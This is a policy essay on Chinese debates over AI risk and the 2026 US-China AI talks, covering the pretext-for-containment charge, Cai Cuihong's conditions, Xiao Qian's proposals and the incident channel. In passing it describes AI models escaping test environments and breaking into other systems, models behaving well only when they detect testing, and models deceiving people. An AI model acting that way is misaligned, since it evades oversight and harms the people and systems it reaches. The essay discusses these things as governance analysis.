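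Proponents may also believe what the formula says. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) places China's approach to AI in a long history of treating science as a main engine of development and state-building. Xue explains Chinese optimism by saying that earlier industrial technologies were already mature when they reached China, so the country did not go through the painful adjustments that Europe and the United States remember. Someone with this view of history could sincerely think that halting AI would do great harm.

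This reading would gain support if proponents defended growth when they had nothing to gain by doing so, and gave their own reasons. Zeng said at Senator Sanders's meeting in Washington that he was not against powerful AI, although Sanders would probably have preferred to hear the opposite. But Zeng knew that people in Beijing could watch the meeting, so his remark is only moderate evidence.

A more cynical view is that the formula lets the state sound cautious without giving anything up. Xie and Qing Yuan both spoke shortly before a meeting of the two presidents, and neither committed China to anything that would slow its companies. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Sheehan told Thompson (2026) that Xi sees AI as a technology that can help a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders have not been drawn to the American idea that everything leads to human-level AI. In the same article,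 Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that Chinese laboratories leave the hard problems of alignment and security to American ones and expect to use the results. A government that shared this expectation could praise safety while leaving the work to American laboratories.

The Qiushi article doesn't entirely fit the cynical view that such warnings are meant only to impress foreigners. An interview in Newsweek would do that better than an article in a Chinese-language journal for Party members. Publication in Qiushi also makes it a little harder for officials to dismiss loss of control as science fiction at home, and they are the people whose behaviour would have to change.

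Zhipu's plan could provide a much better test. Chinese regulators would refute the charge that their caution requires no sacrifice if they delayed a self-training model because they feared losing control of it. If they let it go ahead without checks, the charge would look stronger, and it would matter whether Xue or Zeng objected in public. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Chinese companies could lose customers under such limits, but the limits would not show concern about loss of control, because a government might also want to keep a valuable technology to itself.

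On the present evidence, Zeng probably uses the formula as cover, while Xue probably comes closer to believing it. The criticism that it expresses caution without requiring action best fits the government's own statements, at least until a regulator stops something. The government can find the formula convenient while some of its scholars believe it and others only tolerate it.

### What proponents can offer in talks

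The formula limits what proponents can propose to Americans, whatever they privately think. Cai Cuihong, for example, proposes ways to report incidents, evaluate models, test them by simulated attack and detect deepfakes, along with crisis communication and early warning. China could do all of this while its companies train the most powerful models they can. Cai adds that AI security must not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, which brings the development half of the formula into the talks as well.

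These measures are useful, but their value depends on how quickly AI improves. For example, if tests stop nine out of ten dangerous models before release but companies start building ten times as many, the number released will be the same as before testing began. An emergency plan has a similar weakness, since it helps only with accidents that people can still contain.

For now, the lack of a proposal to limit capability does little harm to the talks, because neither president wants such a limit. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. But an accident could change minds in Washington or Beijing within weeks. Track II meetings exist partly to work out terms before governments want them, and Chinese participants have a strong reason to avoid working on terms for a capability limit.

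Red lines offer a way around the problem. Scholars can discuss them without seeming to oppose growth because Qing Yuan wants them, as does Sun Chenghao in the nuclear field. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have already endorsed delaying the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities. A proponent could suggest that both governments keep any model off the market if it fails a shared test for copying itself. Xie's advice about brakes would support the idea, and proponents could avoid calling it a limit on capability, although it would still limit a company whose best model failed the test.

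## Replies to the charge that AI risk is a pretext for containing China

A government could use a safety test to keep a rival's models off the market, and many Chinese commentators suspect Washington of wanting to do this. They argue that Western talk of AI risk is a pretext for holding back China's development. An official who believes this will see little point in discussing AI risk with Americans.

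### Reactions to the 2023 letter

Chinese critics seem to have made little use of the pretext charge when they first had the chance. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Liu Yukun's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry* (2023) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, replied that not developing such models would be the biggest security risk.

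Zhou did not accuse the Americans of targeting China. According to Ben Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, Zhou thought Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4 and that a pause would not hinder them. It might even have helped them catch up, since it would have stopped the leading American companies. Firstpost, an Indian news site, accused China of having an ulterior motive for supporting the pause.

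Zeng Yi's team surveyed 566 people in China online in the week after the letter appeared. About 33 per cent supported a pause of some kind, 31 per cent opposed one and 30 per cent thought it would not work, according to the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). The opponents said that large models do more good than harm, that people can govern AI without stopping it, that nobody would really stop, or that the models were overrated. The team does not list containment among these reasons. The percentages are a poor guide to national opinion, partly because Zeng had signed the letter himself, as MIRI notes. Several other experts in mainland China and Hong Kong backed the letter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

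### The charge at its strongest

By September 2026 Chinese companies had much more to lose from a slowdown. Qi Xijia's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the leading laboratories to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him.

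Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) says he wanted democratic countries to slow down only to the extent that American companies could keep their lead over China. Global Times replied with an editorial calling his essay a "Cold War playbook" (*China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

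Several Chinese analysts developed the charge in Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University said audits and stricter tests could create such barriers because established companies can absorb the cost, while newcomers would struggle. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics said Amodei's demands reflected a desire to preserve America's advantage in AI. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said no company would really slow down, and that each wanted the others to do so "while they keep running".

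The newspaper's reporters noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. The timing may suggest a commercial motive, but rules that protect Anthropic from competition would also hurt its American rivals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made much the same complaint in Washington.

The charge has a firmer basis in Amodei's own proposal than in guesses about his motives. Under his plan, if American companies are six months ahead of China, they can spend six months on safety without losing their lead. If chip controls put China a year behind, they can spend a year. The plan therefore relies partly on holding China back to give American companies time for safety work, and a Chinese official can object to that even while believing that Amodei is entirely sincere about the danger.

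Named Chinese sceptics who argue the charge in detail are hard to find outside the state-backed newspaper Global Times. Most of those who spoke to the newspaper did so in a single week, and they included a telecoms analyst and trade researchers but no AI safety specialists. Their comments are better evidence of what the newspaper wanted to print than of what Chinese scholars think.

Even Global Times does not treat every American warning about AI as a plot against China. On 10 September it relayed Anthropic researchers' fear that AI could destroy humanity, and the passage that David Cowhig translates in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) does not mention containment. Four days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of "fear-mongering", but he was answering a question about Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. He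 may have been objecting to fear of China more than to fear of AI. The headline of ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) fits that reading.

### American restrictions

The sceptics can point to a long list of American measures, some in force and others still under discussion:

- Chip controls: the first Trump administration restricted individual companies such as Huawei. From 2022 the Biden administration restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and in 2024 it added the fast memory that AI chips need. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University reviewed these steps in an interview, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She thinks the Biden controls were meant to limit how capable China's best models could become.
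- Pressure on other countries: in August 2026 Reuters reported that Washington was preparing to make dozens of countries choose between its AI alliance and Beijing's framework, according to Global Times' *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026).
- A crackdown on copying: after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, debate grew in Washington over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to Xiao. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Amodei's essay urged the government to act against it, as Qi notes.
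- Sanctions and bans: Treasury secretary Scott Bessent then floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards, as Xiao recounts. Cai adds that the administration may restrict Chinese models without announcing a ban, for example by stopping American companies from hosting them.

Commentators outside China also say that American efforts aim to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models (The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*). But calling AI risk a "pretext" implies that Washington gives it as the reason for these efforts. The chip controls would probably stay even if nobody talked about AI risk. Washington restricted Huawei before today's large models existed, and the government that enforces the chip controls is openly scornful of warnings about AI risk. President Trump called AI alarmism a "hoax", and Vice-President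 JD Vance called demands for stronger regulation a "Trojan horse", according to China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026).

Qi's experts, Ma and the trade researcher Li Yong, think that the companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both want to preserve American dominance. They may be right about some individuals. But if asking for a slowdown and refusing one both count as evidence of containment, nothing an American says about the pace of AI could be evidence against the charge.

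Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) made the earlier version of the charge, which concerned American fears of Chinese AI, such as those behind a ban on DeepSeek on Commerce Department devices, rather than fears of AI in general. Chinese institutions raise similar fears about American models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

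### A real danger, whoever names it

Several Chinese writers argue that China should take AI risks seriously even when a rival raises them. A Global Times commentary of 18 September accused forces in Washington of hyping a "China AI threat" to justify tighter chip controls, but also said that the risks are real, that all humanity shares them and that linking them to geopolitics will not make them go away. Xin Qiang of Fudan told Chen that AI governance must not lock in existing advantages, and also worried that rivalry would leave the major powers without basic safeguards.

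The China Daily columnist Zhou Shuchun accepted that fears of losing control were "not entirely unfounded", and cited the models from the American laboratory OpenAI that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Xiao Qian made the same point and added a detail that suits a Chinese audience, that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack.

This reply shows that the danger can be real even if the Americans warning of it have an interest in doing so. It does not answer the objection to Amodei's remedy, because China could agree to check for the danger and still refuse to let the United States do the inspection.

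### What Chinese scientists and company heads have seen

Proponents also point out that Chinese scientists came to worry about AI risk on their own. The Carnegie Endowment traces the concern to a small group of them in the late 2010s, before the US chip controls of 2022. Prominent Chinese figures later signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Loyalty to Washington is an unlikely explanation for Andrew Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

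Xiao also cites two company heads, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who have recently talked in public about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. In Zeng's survey, 81 per cent of respondents who worked on large models wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in services to society. Even Zhou Hongyi, while dismissing the 2023 letter, predicted that a later GPT model would become conscious and said nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems.

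I think this is the best answer to anyone who calls the danger an American invention. It would be stronger if Chinese companies described their own failures. In Xiao's account, Liang and Tang talk about preparing for powerful AI, not about anything their models have done. The escapes that Chinese writers cite happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed them. If DeepSeek reported that one of its models had broken out of a test, a sceptic would struggle to call that American propaganda.

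### Leaving the rules to Washington

Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that the American calls for a slowdown were fundamentally "a fight for the power to define the rules". Wang meant this as an accusation, but it is also a reason to attend the talks, because a country that stays away lets others define the rules.

In September 2026 Xiao criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the renewed official talks, because this left the United States to shape many of the items. Cai argues that the United States still leads in advanced models and chips and is turning that lead into influence over rules. American rules will also reach Chinese companies whether or not Beijing takes part. Zhang Yue notes in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* that companies could face different safety tests in the United States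 and China, which would raise the cost of selling across the border.

This argument largely concedes the charge, because it assumes that Washington will write rules to suit itself if nobody objects. It can persuade even an official who does not care about loss of control, but such an official might join the talks only to block American proposals. A sceptic could also reply that China can write rules with other countries through its own organisation, WAICO. Those rules would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, though, so anyone worried about American models still has to deal with Washington.

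### Cai Cuihong's paradox

Cai makes the fullest case for talking to the United States even while distrusting its motives. She is a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies and deputy director of the university's centre for AI governance. *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) appeared in China Daily on 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing. In it, she expects Washington to keep control of key technologies and international rules, and says that a serious attempt at cooperation has to start by admitting this.

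Her paradox is that, without shared guardrails, the harder each country tries to secure itself through a technological lead, the more insecurity both may create. This resembles the security dilemma, which Xiao, in her exchange with Sisson, credits to the American political scientist John Herz, who proposed it in 1950. Edemilson Paraná describes how it works for AI in Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). American restrictions make China work harder at self-reliance. Chinese progress then convinces Washington that it needs stronger restrictions and faster development, so the two sides can escalate even if neither wants to.

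Cai adds that a country could stay ahead of its rival and still become less safe because of the technology itself. AI is improving faster than governments can write rules, and many of its risks appear only after people across the world have begun to use it. A country in a hurry will release systems it understands poorly. Criminals and terrorists can then use those systems against either country, and armed forces that rely on them are more likely to misjudge each other.

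In the Guancha interview, for example, Cai said Kimi K3 showed that years of chip restrictions had failed to keep Chinese companies from the frontier. She thinks Washington's greatest fear is that further pressure would turn the contest into one over open models that people everywhere build on. She was talking about competition, but the same outcome would affect safety, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Washington's security restrictions could then lead to more powerful models outside anyone's control.

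She expects pressure to raise China's costs first and encourage domestic substitutes later, with a leap in capability only after a long time, if at all. She does not claim that pressure always backfires, and says it could entrench the gap if Chinese companies merely duplicate each other's work. That outcome would contradict half of the paradox, because American restrictions would have made the United States safer from China. American companies could still lose control of their own models, though, so the other half would hold.

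Cai argues that the more determined Washington is to stay ahead, the longer the rivalry will last and the more both countries need guardrails. Unlike the replies about the danger, this argument could persuade even an official who accepts everything the sceptics say about American motives.

### Her three conditions

Cai's proposed guardrails include risk alerts, incident reports, compatible technical standards and limits on high-risk uses. She wants them to be based on reciprocity, boundaries and openness, each of which addresses a particular fear.

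**Reciprocity** means that neither country writes the standards while the other submits to inspection. China can support common formats for evaluating models, shared terms for risks and exchanges on testing methods. But it will not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States defines alone, or treat one country's test results as an international standard. She also rules out using safety evaluation as a pretext for intrusive audits of training data, core engineering details or model weights, the learned numbers that amount to the model itself.

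The refusal to share model weights matters less than it seems to, since many leading Chinese companies publish theirs. Access to training data matters more. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, inspectors who see only its answers may miss this, and they could learn a good deal from how its developer trained it. Cai's wording might leave room for audits that both countries accept on equal terms. But in August she said joint work on testing was possible "without touching commercial secrets or core technologies", which suggests that she would refuse inspectors this access even if the Americans granted it. American companies would probably be just as reluctant.

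Cai would limit what either government may do in the name of safety. She would let the two countries discuss cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, autonomous systems that escape control, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI's role in nuclear command. She would protect civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange from sweeping security claims. This protection is her most direct answer to the containment charge, because the agreement itself would guard against what the sceptics fear.

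But the two lists overlap. An open-source model that can break into a power grid belongs on both. Amodei wants Washington to stop Chinese companies from using powerful chips in data centres abroad. He would call this a security measure, while Cai would presumably call it a restriction on cloud services. The two governments would need a rule for these cases, such as a level of hacking ability above which a model loses its protection.

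**Openness** means that a few technological powers should not run AI governance by themselves. Cai wants developing countries to help write the rules in the United Nations, international standards bodies and groupings such as BRICS. Washington would find it harder to dictate terms there. Openness also suits China commercially, because Cai wants leading countries to help poorer ones with open-source tools and low-cost deployment, and she lists both among China's strengths. It matters less for a hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting accidents, which would work without other members.

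### Talks while the chip controls stay

Cai does not make talks conditional on ending chip controls. In her article she asks only that guardrails not create "new technology barriers", and in August she said that cooperation on advanced chips was unlikely soon. Zhang Yue goes further and proposes "competitive red lines and a cooperation list", which would keep strict restrictions on advanced chip design and military AI while the two countries worked together on safety and basic science. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University describe American sanctions as increasingly systematic but see considerable room for cooperation on AI safety (Lu and Cai, *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, 2025).

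Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The request is modest, and compliance is easy to check. But it would not reassure a sceptic for long, because Washington could announce the sanctions a week after the meeting.

Chinese experts who set any of these conditions concede part of the charge, since they would not ask for protection from unfair safety reviews unless they thought such reviews were likely. But the concession makes the case for talks more credible in Beijing, and the conditions give American officials something to accept or reject. A sceptic can still object that China would be discussing safety with a country that continues to restrict its access to chips. The objection is weak against what Cai proposes, such as incident reports and common testing methods, because China would give up almost nothing. It would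 be much stronger if Washington asked China to limit its models while keeping the chip controls in place.

Ma's suspicion has a counterpart in Washington. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted the remark but still wants the administration to discuss the pace of AI development with China. Beijing could test both claims by offering to slow its companies down if American companies did the same and each side could check the other. If Washington accepted, the charge that Americans want only China to slow down would be very hard to maintain. A refusal would prove less, because American officials might refuse only because they doubted that they could detect cheating. Cai, Xiao and Zhang do not include such an offer in their proposed conditions, and the formula of development and security would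 make it difficult for any of them to suggest one.

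## Xiao Qian's proposals and the official talks of 2026

In three articles between March and September 2026, Xiao Qian of CISS listed topics the Chinese and US governments could discuss while they went on competing. She does not ask either country to slow down. Officials resumed talks in the same months, so her proposals can be compared with what the officials did.

### What is wrong with calling it a race

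Xiao (2026) recalls in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that for much of the past decade Chinese and American AI researchers met at the same conferences, and that these contacts led to early agreement on ideas such as meaningful human control. She thinks relations have become much worse since then and blames American policy, saying that officials in Washington stopped treating AI as a broadly useful technology, made it a matter of national security and began to talk of "winning the AI race".

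She returned to the phrase on 13 May, as President Trump's visit to Beijing began. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) accepts that no major power wants to fall behind. She objects that people who see AI only as a race judge a joint safety measure by whether it helps the other side, and so reject measures that would help both.

Suppose a shared test for dangerous models is worth 5 units to China and 3 to the United States. An American official who cares about safety should accept it, but one who counts only the gap between the countries would refuse because China gains 2 more. When both sides count only the gap, no agreement can please both, because any gain in one country's relative position is a loss in the other's.

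Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has said beating China is what mainly matters in AI. His government still agreed to talks, so the race narrative does not rule out cooperation, though it may limit what the two sides can discuss. After meeting Xi's delegation in November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. An official who believes this will hesitate to share any testing method that might also help a Chinese laboratory build better models.

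In March and May, Xiao directed nearly all her criticism at Washington. But Beijing also wants to lead in AI, and in its 2017 national AI plan it set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xiao's September article is more balanced. She points out that Washington asks to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions, and that Beijing asks for serious technical talks without publicly explaining what it wants from them.

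### Cooperation without trust

Xiao has also changed her mind about trust. In November 2025 she put rebuilding it first, but by March 2026 she thought it unrealistic to expect strategic trust over AI. She wanted limited cooperation, "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

Xiao attributes the difficulty to different diplomatic habits. Western governments tend to think that rules and openness gradually create trust, while Chinese diplomats more often want trust before they cooperate. An American might therefore offer to exchange test results to build trust, while a Chinese official might want some trust before sharing any, and each would probably find the other evasive.

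This contrast is somewhat oversimplified. In 2014, when relations were already tense, the Chinese and US defence ministries agreed to notify each other of major military activities and set rules for encounters between their ships. Beijing can evidently accept rules before trust exists if it finds them useful, so Xiao's newer position is more realistic than her old one.

Narrow topics suit such a relationship. The two countries can cooperate on a technical risk without sharing values or merging institutions, and a dispute over chips need not stop specialists from discussing pathogens. A broad agreement would be easier to wreck, because either side could block all of it over a single disagreement. The drawback of narrow topics is that officials can report progress on one small measure after another while AI models improve too quickly for them to keep up.

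### The September programme

Xiao published her most complete set of proposals on 3 September, a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. She divides the risks into the same three categories as Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on society as a whole).

She expects early progress to be easiest on misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. Her May article singles out cyberattacks and biological misuse, as the scientists' London statement had done a month earlier. She suggests that the governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities both regard as unacceptable. They could also make their methods for labelling AI-generated content compatible and cooperate against deepfakes and fraud.

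The negative lists would be harder to agree on than their place under "non-state actors" suggests. Both governments can easily condemn a gang that shuts down a hospital. But American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of American energy, water and transport operators, and Beijing denied it. A list that also bound the two states would matter far more, but each government would suspect the other of breaking it.

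On malfunctions, Xiao wants a technical working group that meets regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and ways of classifying risks and reporting incidents. She also wants venues, either online or in third countries, where experts can disagree openly without worrying that taking part will hurt them or their employers. One fear she mentions is that future travel or academic exchanges could become more difficult.

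American supporters of talks have made it harder to get well-informed Chinese engineers to attend. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials argued in July that the dialogue would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible way to argue for the talks in Washington, but it gives Chinese security officials a reason to keep their best-informed engineers at home, even if the talks are held in Singapore or Geneva.

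Xiao thinks systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive, and that the two governments could show goodwill by working together on protecting children, employment and education. These topics are probably easy to discuss, but they are also the ones on which each country least needs the other. China, for example, can set rules for children's chatbots without consulting the United States. The two countries need each other more on loss of control, because a country cannot find out on its own that a foreign laboratory has lost control of a model.

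### Contact points and political conditions

For serious incidents, Xiao proposes that each country start with emergency contact points in its relevant agencies and later develop them into a fuller crisis mechanism. Officials could use the contact points to report unexpected behaviour by an advanced model, a large failure affecting infrastructure or a newly found vulnerability. She had already recommended crisis communication in March, but the September version is more useful because it gives each government a small first step.

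She also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety researchers have most of the knowledge about advanced models, while governments have the authority to handle a national crisis. A phone line to an official is of limited use if the official cannot understand what has gone wrong or has no engineer to ask.

Politically, Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, and to stop presenting every development in AI as a move in their rivalry. Her criticism of Beijing for publishing no agenda is unusually direct for someone in her position.

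A month later, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, partly filled the gap. Citing someone involved on the Chinese negotiating side, it listed three subjects for the next round. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue in November will discuss") proposes that the two sides first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. It also proposes giving more countries a say. This is a good agenda, particularly the question about failing to report, but it is not an official document, and Beijing could drop any of it without explanation.

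### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The governments said little about it over the summer. On 7 September, when a reporter asked about rumours of a meeting within weeks, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in communication on AI, according to Xinhua.

They held their first session later that month in the United States, as part of the eighth round of their trade talks. Global Times reported the Commerce Ministry's announcement on 24 September. Bessent called the weekend's discussions on trade and AI very successful (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). He told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on a line for AI incidents and that officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen about two months later (Phoenix Television, 2026).

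Diplomats and technology officials led the fruitless Geneva talks in 2024. Trade negotiators, who are handling the new talks, can get a decision quickly because they meet often and have direct access to their leaders. But because they also bargain over tariffs, they may be tempted to treat safety as another concession to exchange. They are also unlikely to know how to evaluate a model, which is the gap Xiao warned about.

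During Xi's state visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two presidents agreed to set up the line for incidents and to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments published their accounts within hours of each other, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

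The two accounts also differ on the name, since the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference may be harmless, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But an official who took "SI incident" in the usual, stronger sense might not report an ordinary model that had hacked into a power company.

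The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts saw value in working groups that could stop disputes from growing. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)).

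### How the incident channel would have to work

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

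If a Chinese company discovered that an AI agent had left its test environment and reached the servers of a hospital in Ohio, it would first have to tell its own government, which it might not want to do because the regulator could punish it. An official would then have to judge the report serious enough to pass on and know which American office to contact. The Treasury, which pushed for the channel, does not protect hospitals' computers. Someone at the right office would have to understand the message and reach the hospital before the agent did more damage.

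Xiao's contact points would help one government report an escape to the other. Yuyuan Tantian's deadlines would also help, because an official with six hours to report has less freedom to wait for instructions. But neither proposal makes the company report the escape to begin with. Each country would need its own rule requiring companies to do so, preferably with lighter penalties for those that report early.

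A channel like this also depends on each side reporting incidents that embarrass it. In the Ohio case, China would be telling Washington that a Chinese company had accidentally attacked an American hospital. It would have good reason to do so if the Americans were likely to discover the intrusion anyway, since they might otherwise think it was deliberate. If the agent had left no trace, China would be tempted to stay silent. Yuyuan Tantian argues that there should be consequences for failing to report, but the two governments have not announced any.

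### Shenzhen and the missing round

Chinese officials said very little about the round due in November. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge (Beijing Daily, 2026). Bessent gave more detail. He said on 10 November that he expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

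On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. According to AsiaOne, the new measures also cover chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Four days earlier, a China Daily editorial had accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The United States announced the measures three days before the presidents met, although Xiao had asked it not to impose new restrictions just before talks.

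Trump and Xi met anyway on 19 November, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they also discussed trade, farm exports and Iran, so they cannot have discussed AI in much depth. Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described an understanding that people should take part in military decisions. The official Chinese account from Xinhua does not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

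The public record does not show that the two governments had held the November round by early December. The trade officials who might have held it met by video on 13 November, and Xinhua lists tariffs and farm trade among their topics but not AI. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published an article by Abiri (2026) on what the dialogue should discuss next, with a caption that still described the round as due that month. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, and Washington might also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. But neither government has announced a result on the main unsettled issues, testing and the terms of the incident channel.

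The chip restrictions may have caused the delay, though no official has said so. The negotiators could equally have been busy with trade, where their truce expires in January. The presidents' December meeting in Miami gives officials another date to work towards.

### The proposals and the results

The table compares Xiao's main proposals with what the two governments had publicly done by early December. "Partly adopted" means the governments accepted the aim without announcing working arrangements, or did only some of what she proposed.

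| Xiao's proposal | What the governments did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI safety | Agreed in May and held a first session in September | Adopted |
| A channel for major AI incidents | Agreed in September, but announced no thresholds, staff or procedures | Partly adopted |
| Emergency contact points in named agencies | Named none | Absent |
| Joint action against misuse | The presidents accepted the aim, according to Wang, but announced no measures | Partly adopted |
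| Protected infrastructure and "negative lists" of cyber activities | Announced neither | Absent |
| Compatible labels for AI content, and action on deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud | Reported progress against online fraud in general, but nothing specific to AI | Absent |
| Shared work on testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange in November, but neither side has reported one | Absent |
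| A regular technical working group | Announced none | Absent |
| Safe venues for experts | Announced none | Absent |
| Confidence-building on military AI | Bessent described an understanding on human involvement, which China has not confirmed | Partly adopted |
| Cooperation on children, jobs and education | Announced none | Absent |
| Risk notices through international bodies | Trump rejected any global mechanism to control AI | Absent |
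| No new restrictions just before talks | The United States tightened chip controls three days before Shenzhen | Absent |
| A published Chinese agenda | Three topics appeared through a state media account, but no official agenda | Partly adopted |

The presidents mostly adopted the proposals they could carry out with a sentence in a joint announcement. The missing proposals require continuing work by ministries, such as appointing staff, writing tests or getting visas for researchers. Such gaps are normal two months after a summit, and several could close quickly. For example, a government can name a contact point within a day once it has decided which agency is responsible.

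Other gaps reflect disagreement. Trump has rejected global control of AI, and in Shenzhen he again opposed strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance. Xiao's proposal for notices through international bodies is therefore unlikely to succeed while Trump is president, even though it is much weaker than the kind of control he fears. The United States could easily pause sanctions before talks, as Xiao wants, but American officials do not seem to think they need to.

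The results also count against some of Xiao's expectations. She thought social questions such as children's safety would be the easiest way to show goodwill, but neither government has mentioned them among the results. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite new restrictions, so a summit does not require a period without them beforehand. Such a period may still matter for a working group of engineers, who gain less than presidents do from being seen together.

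### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

Xiao recommended crisis communication in March, and the governments agreed on an incident channel in September. The timing alone does not show that officials took her advice, though they may well have read her articles, and advising them is part of her institute's job.

But several other explanations fit the same dates. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had already proposed incident reporting, and both governments know the history of military hotlines. According to Berkowitz, Bessent concentrated on the channel in the talks before the summit, so the Americans may have pushed hardest for it. Two days after the summit results came out, a foreign reporter suggested to China's Foreign Ministry that the new arrangement looked more like the American approach than the Chinese one. The spokesman did not claim the idea for China, but replied that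 China supported the United Nations as the main channel and was also willing to talk to Washington (Sputnik, 2026).

Officials can also influence scholars, since a scholar who briefs them may learn what they are preparing and then recommend it in public. When Xiao published her fullest list on 3 September, the governments had been planning their dialogue for more than three months.

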